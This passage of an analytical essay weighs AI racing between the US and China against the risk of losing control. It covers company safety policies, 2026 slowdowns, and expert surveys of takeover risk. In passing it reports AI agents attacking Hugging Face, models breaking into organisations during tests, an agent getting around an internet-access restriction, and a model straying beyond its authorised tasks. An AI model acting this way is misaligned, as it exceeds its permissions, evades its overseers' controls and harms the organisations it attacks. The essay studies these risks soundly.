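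Their optimism about inspections also depends on the most advanced AI continuing to need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. They concede that checking would be harder if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or to use far less computing power. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

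### Real values for the lead, enmity and safety

None of these models is based on measurements of the actual race between the United States and China. Applying the formula *D*/*e* to that race requires converting a lead in months into units of safety, which depends on how long full precautions would take. Suppose the American lead is six months and Chinese enmity is 0.5. If full precautions take a year, *D* is 0.5 and the risk is zero. If they take five years, *D* is 0.1 and the risk is 80 percent. When Amodei imagines a country spending six months of a two-year lead on safety, he assumes that about six months would be enough, but nobody knows whether it would be.

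Enmity is just as hard to measure. The enmity that matters most may be Xi's own, and he has reasons to hide it. If he seems terrified of an American victory, Washington may offer concessions, or it may conclude that he is about to attack. People within each government also disagree, and several companies in each country are racing each other, with profits as well as national security at stake.

The models also assume that safety work only puts a developer at a disadvantage. In practice, some safety work makes AI more useful, because customers and armies want systems that follow instructions. A company would do that work even in a close race, so the models may overestimate how much safety work it would cut. It would be most likely to cut work that brings no sales, such as months of extra testing to check whether an AI system is deceiving its developers.

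The models assume that a team taking full precautions never causes a disaster, so all the danger in them comes from racing. If AI might escape control even when its developers are patient, restraint cannot remove all the risk, and the case for restraint depends on how much risk racing adds.

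## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

Race models assume that developers take fewer precautions when a rival is close. What the leading companies did in 2026 only partly supports this. Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, citing other developers' behaviour. But Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed their work several times that year, even though the two companies were probably only months apart.

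### Promises that depend on competitors

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company said the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. An October 2024 revision kept what the company called "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

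Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that commitment. Anthropic explained that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for pressure it expected and did not claim that competition had already forced it to take too much risk.

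The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It recommends, for example, that any developer whose AI can automate research should make a strong argument that the AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to run tests, keep detailed logs and publish reports, but it does not guarantee that the AI will be safe.

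Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has such a model and no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but this promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is level with a rival that lacks strong safety measures, which is the most dangerous situation in race models.

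Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has also said that the company may pause in other situations. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing", which leaves the decision entirely to the company.

Supporters and critics of the rewrite disagree about how much it changed. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who had pushed for the rewrite pointed out that earlier versions already warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a "massive" change. The earlier warning did make the promise weaker than it looked, but Anthropic would have had to revise the policy publicly before breaking the promise, which it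 no longer has to do.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. This problem had little to do with rivals. Removing that disincentive may make the company's risk reports more honest, but it also means that an alarming report has fewer automatic consequences.

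Other developers have written similar conditions into their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

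### The slowdowns of 2026

Despite the weaker promise, Anthropic delayed a powerful model that spring. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, dates the delay from February to June and quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The delay was partial, because Anthropic gave selected partners a preview version in April.

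The summer's slowdowns followed accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

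OpenAI paused again in September. On 20 September it stopped a training run in which an agent had got around a restriction on its internet access. It then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India reported that this incident triggered the pause, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. At the end of the month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks during internal tests.

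Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. Four days earlier, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither company "is acting responsibly", as Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Amodei said he had changed his mind for two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had shown how a large group of misaligned systems might behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

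He had not supported a pause in 2023, because he thought models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 models could deceive people and carry out attacks, so researchers had something to study. He believed "an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment research. When he presented his plan, he linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with the same theme.

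OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Since October Anthropic has also let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine its internal data and interview its staff. In November METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. He said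 that no incident had prompted this delay of at least six weeks and that the company would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

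These cases show that companies can slow down without waiting for every rival to do the same. But most of the delays lasted weeks, and several came only after AI systems had caused harm or escaped a restriction. If the first serious failure is irreversible, a company that waits for such a warning will act too late.

### American rivals and Chinese rivals

When companies explain why they might relax their safeguards, they mostly cite other developers in general. Anthropic's explanation for its February rewrite and its appendix on competitors do not mention China. The companies bring up China when they argue against stopping altogether. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

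Competition among American AI companies leaves much less time for safety than competition with Chinese ones. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead depends on its lead over every competitor. If OpenAI were two months behind Anthropic, the promise would probably not apply, even if the best Chinese company were two years behind. Tighter chip controls could therefore widen the American lead over China while leaving much of the pressure on Anthropic unchanged.

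An American law could reduce that pressure by imposing the same delay on every company in the country. Companies would struggle to arrange this themselves, because competitors who agree to limit their products can break antitrust law. In September Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. In November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded outside evaluators, and would make companies wait before using a new model to build the next one. It would also block models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

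Competition between companies can also spread good practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators soon after Anthropic did.

Amodei acknowledges that this works best for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate. He adds that neither company has given its evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly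 because both have trade secrets to protect.

### Whether companies would spend a larger lead

Anthropic shares Amodei's view that a larger American lead over China would make AI development safer. It expects that if Chinese laboratories were level or close behind, companies in both countries would release models faster, "without taking prudent pre-deployment safety measures". Governments might also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A lead over China would have some value even if American companies remained closely matched, because Congress would have less reason to fear falling behind and might be more willing to slow them all down.

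The present lead looks too short for Amodei's plan, by his own figures. He wants an extra year or two, but he does not want democracies to slow down by more than their lead, which he estimates is seldom more than 6 to 12 months. For his plan to work, the lead would have to grow to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, or Chinese progress would have to slow as well.

If American companies slowed down, Chinese progress might also slow somewhat, even without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Chinese developers distill American models and copy methods that American companies have already tested. If American companies held back finished models for six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer for models to learn from,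 and the gap might stay about the same. Limits on American computing power or on using AI for research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. This estimate is quite uncertain because nobody has tried such a slowdown.

The larger doubt is whether companies would use a longer lead for safety at all. The United States was ahead of China by most estimates in 2026, yet Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed by METR's measure. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before it listed its shares in November. It did delay the training of a later model and the general release of some others.

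Outsiders also cannot fully check the training delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. But the company told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

Even a real delay to one stage of training may hardly slow AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay, so it can start the later training run with better methods.

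The 14-day wait would have a larger effect. If a developer applied it throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland expects it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. For the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require, Lifland's estimates are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. All of these are middle estimates from very wide ranges, and those for the longer wait assume that companies apply it to every small improvement from January 2027.

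Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer far too small. He imagines six more generations of Claude before AI becomes critically dangerous, and six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

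The delay of Mythos remains the best evidence for Anthropic's side. According to Amodei, the company had a lead of several months and gave up a significant part of it for safety. The argument for a larger lead depends on the leading company making this kind of choice, but this was one decision by a company that advertises its caution, and the estimate of how much lead it gave up is Amodei's own. A company less interested in safety might have used the same months to extend its lead.

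Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its six-week training delay. This suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do the company much harm. It doesn't show that they liked the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day, when MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. Investors might react very differently to a year-long delay, especially if OpenAI kept working.

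### The cost of safety measures

Even a company in a close race could afford some safety measures. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of laws that require developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, at about $5 million and $15 million, and assumed that a large company might spend $25 million on similar work. Training a model like GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most about 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from staff time, complexity and delay, and suggested a total of about 1 percent of training costs.

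Alexander puts a tenfold advantage in computing power at one to two years, which also gives a rough way to convert higher training costs into lost time. If each tenfold increase is worth *T* years of progress, a measure that raises training costs by a fraction *x* shortens the lead by *T* × log₁₀(1 + *x*). A rule that took away half of the developers' computing power would shorten it by *T* × log₁₀(2).

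| Cost of the measure | Lead lost if *T* is 1 year | Lead lost if *T* is 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs rise by 1% | about 2 days | about 3 days |
| Training costs rise by 10% | about 15 days | about 30 days |
| Half of all computing power | about 4 months | about 7 months |

On these figures, testing alone would hardly affect a lead of several months. Alexander argues that selling advanced American chips to China would do far more damage, since it could reduce America's advantage in computing power from 10–30 times to about two times. He concedes that future safety rules might be strict enough to slow American AI substantially. His estimate came from informal conversations and covers only modest rules, so it provides little evidence about what it would take to make a superintelligent system safe.

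Stronger measures take more people, computers and time away from improving models. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from that work to safety, security and related teams, and plans to move more than 100 other employees. It also trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder. During a waiting period, the company can't use its best research tool for capability work, while a rival may be using its own. A company that holds back a finished model also loses sales that could have paid for more computing power.

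The most important measure is to wait until developers know how to control much more capable systems, and nobody can estimate what that would cost. Amodei asks for a year or two. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American companies to resume, but to go only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

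## What experts and forecasters estimate

Anyone weighing a Chinese lead against the dangers of racing needs to know how much racing raises the chance of losing control of AI. Most published estimates instead give the total chance of a catastrophe. A researcher who puts that chance at 10 percent has usually averaged over futures in which countries race and futures in which they hold back, without saying how the risk differs between them.

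The same total can fit very different views of racing. Suppose the researcher's total is 10 percent and she thinks racing is 80 percent likely. If she expects a 5 percent risk under restraint, she must expect about 11 percent under racing, so racing adds about 6 percentage points. If she expects a 9 percent risk under restraint, racing adds only about 1 point. A very high total doesn't mean racing adds a lot, either. Someone who expects a 99 percent risk with racing and 98 percent without it thinks racing adds 1 point, compared with 10 points for someone whose figures are 15 and 5 percent.

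### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes its 2023 survey, in which each participant answered one of three questions about extinction. The general version asked for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent. Another version covered only the next 100 years, and a third covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI.

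AI Impacts collected answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general question had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. Across all three versions, 51 percent of researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

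The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers, so using it in a calculation gives that minority more weight.

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The low response rate could have biased the results in either direction. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that these surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about the field. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because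 those companies now publish less.

Survey estimates can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer to a similar question was about 50 percent, ten times the median among researchers in 2023. The audience answered more than two years later, and the wording was slightly different, but much of the gap probably arose because worried people chose to attend.

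The wording of a question also affects the estimates. In the survey published in 2026, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. If wording can shift a date that far, it could also greatly shift estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

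The general question also doesn't say who would disempower humanity, so some respondents may have counted a permanent dictatorship that used AI to rule the world. Their answers would then combine the risk of such a dictatorship, which racing is supposed to prevent, with the risk of losing control of AI, which racing makes worse.

When AI Impacts asked about the two dangers separately, more researchers worried about tyranny. About 70 percent thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. People who work on existential risk may lean the same way. In a February 2026 survey of people due to attend a summit for leaders in that field, 43 of 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from seizing power with AI, while on average respondents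 wanted slightly fewer for preventing takeover by misaligned AI. But someone can worry more about tyranny because governments already use AI for surveillance, or because fewer people are working on the problem, and still think loss of control would be worse.

The researchers were divided when asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic: 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of 2026, but the surveys asked different questions, so their figures don't measure any change.

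### The forecasting tournament and its successor

Researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest the institute held from June to October 2022, partly to compare experts with "superforecasters", people who had consistently predicted shorter-term events accurately. The 169 participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

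The median expert gave a 12 percent chance that by 2100 AI would kill at least 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, and the median superforecaster gave 2 percent, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*. Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?* puts the estimates for outright extinction from AI at 3 percent for the experts and less than 1 percent for the superforecasters. The tournament's organisers had hoped that months of discussion would bring the two groups closer together, but in most categories of risk it did not, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

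These figures are now out of date. The institute has since set up a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and asked it nearly the same question between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* gives the overall estimates, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' estimates for slow and rapid progress.

| Chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
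|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Median expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 was less than half the estimate from 2022, and the gap between the groups had narrowed from sixfold to about twofold. The panel has different members, so the drop doesn't show that experts became less worried. Among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, the median rose between 2023 and 2024.

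By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions from the 2022 forecasts had answers, and experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to the scores AI reached on three tests. For MATH, a test of mathematical problems, experts had given the result a 21.4 percent chance and superforecasters 9.3 percent. For MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the figures were 25 and 7.2 percent.

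This counts somewhat against the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, since people who expect slow progress have less reason to expect a catastrophe soon. But even if they are wrong about the speed of progress, they could still be right that society would cope with it. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes on this scale, because none has happened.

Waiting a few years will barely help show which group is more accurate. The superforecasters gave a 99.9 percent probability that no catastrophe would happen by 2030, and the experts gave 99.7 percent, so if none happens, the result will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.002 to 1. In another project, the institute asked worried and sceptical forecasters which developments by 2030 might bring their views closer. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about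 5 percent of the gap between them.

### From near zero to near certainty

Individual estimates vary far more than the medians. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers the risk effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Field surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. The survey also found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control. Knowing the arguments for concern doesn't make someone right, since people who already find them convincing may be more likely to study them.

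Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold the bleakest position. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training and can't inspect their plans. They expect a system that can rewrite itself to lose the goals its developers tried to instil, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If they are right, it hardly matters whether an American or a Chinese company builds superintelligence with present methods, or whether the company spends a few more months testing it. Racing would be barely riskier than slightly slower development, but far riskier than not building superintelligence at all.

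LeCun doesn't expect anyone to lose control of AI, so in his view that risk doesn't depend on which country builds it. Someone who agreed with him could compare American and Chinese leadership based solely on what people would do with AI.

Between these extremes, many estimates are close to 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as saying in September 2026 that AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of causing human extinction within a decade. The same week, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

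Some people inside the companies give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a much lower estimate from members of the forecasting website Metaculus, who in March 2026 put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points.

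When several people estimate 10 percent, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read the same papers and see each other's figures. Ten percent is also a natural choice for a danger that seems serious but unlikely. In an extreme example, Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models, and their answers centred on 10 percent. The models had probably learned from published expert surveys, so their answers added little new evidence.

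People's errors can be correlated in the same way. If the errors of the 1,489 researchers who answered the latest extinction questions had a pairwise correlation of 0.1, averaging their answers would be only as accurate as averaging about ten independent ones. A bigger survey would hardly help, because averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares.

In 2022 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He broke the estimate into steps, which makes it easier to check. The steps included whether people would become able to build AI that plans strategically, whether they would have strong reasons to build it, and whether such systems would seek power in ways nobody intended. He multiplied the probabilities and got a figure above 10 percent. Reviewers who used the same steps reached quite different totals.

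Carlsmith's figure is older than ChatGPT, but his method is still useful because racing would affect only some of the steps. If there are six steps, each with a probability of 70 percent, the total risk is about 12 percent. If racing raises one step to 85 percent, perhaps because companies release systems they don't understand, the total rises to about 14 percent. If it raises two steps to 85 percent, the total is about 17 percent. People could then debate how racing affects a particular decision instead of debating the total risk.

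### Estimates that change with speed and effort

The panel's estimates for slow and rapid progress are among the few that give the risk under different conditions. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 10 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the risk is higher with faster progress because governments and society have less time to adapt.

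Not all 8 points can be attributed to racing. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. A delay of a few months would not move the world from one to the other. If American restraint shifted 10 percentage points of probability from the rapid scenario to the slow one, the risk would fall by roughly 0.8 points. Technical obstacles might also slow progress, whether or not countries were racing.

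The panel's question also differs from one about loss of control. Its members had in mind engineered diseases, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation as well as AI that nobody could stop. But a takeover in which AI left nearly everyone alive and powerless would not count. There is also no good figure for how likely rapid progress is. The institute once reported what looked like a 23 percent chance by 2030. After readers objected, it clarified that the figure was experts' prediction of the share of the panel who would later say the rapid scenario fitted best (*Introducing LEAP*).

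Faster AI progress could also increase the risk of authoritarianism. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten to stay about the same. The United States is one of the eight democracies, so racing might damage the democracy that makes an American lead attractive.

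*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two levels of effort to reduce AI risks, not two speeds of AI development. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, only five remained above 10 percent, including concentrated power and the dangerous capabilities of AI systems. This suggests that moderate effort can reduce the risks a lot, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. Safeguards that prevent such losses might fail against a superintelligent system.

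In a LessWrong discussion, *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, a commenter said the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt believes that AI companies need to spend only 5 percent more on safety than their short-term commercial interests would justify. Greenblatt clarified that this would give a "reasonable chance" of avoiding AI takeover, with perhaps a 50 percent chance of takeover remaining. He has guessed that a takeover would, in expectation, kill about half of the people alive, and that it would cause extinction about a quarter of the time.

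Another commenter asked him how much it would take to lower the risk to 25, 10 or 1 percent. The comparison needs answers like these, because the effect of racing is the difference between the risk with the effort that racing allows and the risk with the effort that restraint would allow. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives these figures.

| Safety effort | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|
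| A little more than companies find profitable | 50% |
| The leader also spends six months of its lead on safety | 35% |
| An international agreement allows several years of work | 15% |

If racing means the scenario in the first row, it adds 15 percentage points of risk compared with using six months of the lead, and 35 points compared with an agreement. But a government can't be sure of reaching an agreement. If an attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and failure leads back to the first-row scenario, the average risk is 39.5 percent, so racing adds 10.5 points compared with trying for an agreement.

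Even real figures of this kind would likely overstate what a slowdown alone could achieve. A world with enough political will for a long slowdown would probably also have better regulators, more safety researchers and more cautious executives, and these advantages would account for some of the difference between the rows.

Many estimates give the risk under only one scenario. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. How strongly this supports the case against racing depends on how much lower he thinks the risk would be with regulation. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, published in 2023, Holden Karnofsky wrote that the world had a real chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the effort to prevent it hardly grew. He still considered low effort dangerous,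 so extra care could help.

### Two fifths and three fifths

In the same LessWrong discussion, one commenter tentatively guessed that about two fifths of the harm from China winning the AI race would come from a higher risk of misaligned AI taking over, and three fifths from a worse future if AI did not take over. The second part would include a future in which the CCP used obedient AI to take over the world.

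The split implies that takeover is much more likely if China wins. On the illustrative scale used earlier, an American lead was worth 92 points, a Chinese lead 52 and loss of control 0. If the chance of takeover is 30 percent when the United States wins, it would have to be about 46 percent when China wins for takeover to account for two fifths of the harm. This calculation counts each extra takeover as the loss of an American-led future, or 92 points. The safety tests of Chinese models are much too indirect to establish a gap of that size.

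Some of the gap might come from racing rather than from anything about Chinese developers. The commenter pointed out that China is more likely to win if the race is close, and that a close race probably makes takeover more likely whoever wins. Someone who simply compared worlds where China won with worlds where the United States won would therefore blame China for part of the danger of racing. If the United States sped up to prevent a Chinese win, it could increase the risk that makes up the two fifths.

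Other people in the discussion weighed the two dangers differently. One thought most people who feared a Chinese win were worried about how good the long-term future would be, not about takeover. Another cared somewhat more about giving the United States a lead it could use for safety work than about how the CCP would use obedient AI, but would not have been surprised to reverse that ranking within six months. A third had heard the same people stress takeover at one time and Chinese values at another, and suspected they chose whichever reason their listener would find more convincing.

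## Extinction compared with a bad human future

A scale that gives a free future 100 points, a permanent dictatorship 20 and loss of control 0 contains a moral judgement. Some people would put the dictatorship much closer to 100, because they think almost any future that people survive is far better than extinction. Others would put it below zero.

### The case for putting extinction first

Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for treating extinction as a separate kind of disaster at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the loss in going from 99 to 100 percent was very much greater than the loss in going from peace to 99 percent, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for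 another billion years. If 1 percent of people survived, their descendants could rebuild and use most of that time.

In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Nick Bostrom supposed that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years. If each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Settling space or creating digital minds could make the number of future lives far larger.

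Bostrom had already applied this reasoning to the speed of progress in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. Delay wastes the energy that stars give off before anyone can use it. But the stars will last for billions of years, so he calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By this standard, delaying a year or two for extra safety work would lose almost nothing, unless the delay changes who leads.

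Survivors can also improve their society. Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1750, and every country has since abolished it, at least in law. If humanity had died out in 1750, that reform would never have happened. Russell relied on the same hope when he told Hook that tyrannies end.

### When bad rule is permanent

These arguments assume that people can recover from the lesser disaster. The survivors in Parfit's example have lost almost everyone but are free to rebuild. Under lock-in, the regime could prevent any recovery even if everyone were still alive.

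The size of the future does not affect how bad permanent rule is relative to extinction. Suppose *N* people will live in the future if humanity survives, and each life is worth *v* in a free world and *w* under the regime. Extinction loses *Nv*, while permanent rule loses *N*(*v* − *w*). The harm of permanent rule, as a share of the harm of extinction, is therefore 1 − *w*/*v*, whatever *N* is. If a life under the regime is worth a fifth as much as a free one, permanent rule is 80 percent as bad as extinction.

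If the regime eventually falls, its harm relative to extinction depends on how long the future would last. A regime that ruled for 1,000 years out of a billion would do less than a millionth of the harm of extinction. On this view, nearly all the long-term harm of a Chinese lead comes from the chance that the regime becomes permanent. A Chinese lead is about 20 percent as bad as extinction if that chance is 25 percent, and 0.8 percent as bad if it is 1 percent. Both figures assume that the alternative to a Chinese lead is certain to be a free future.

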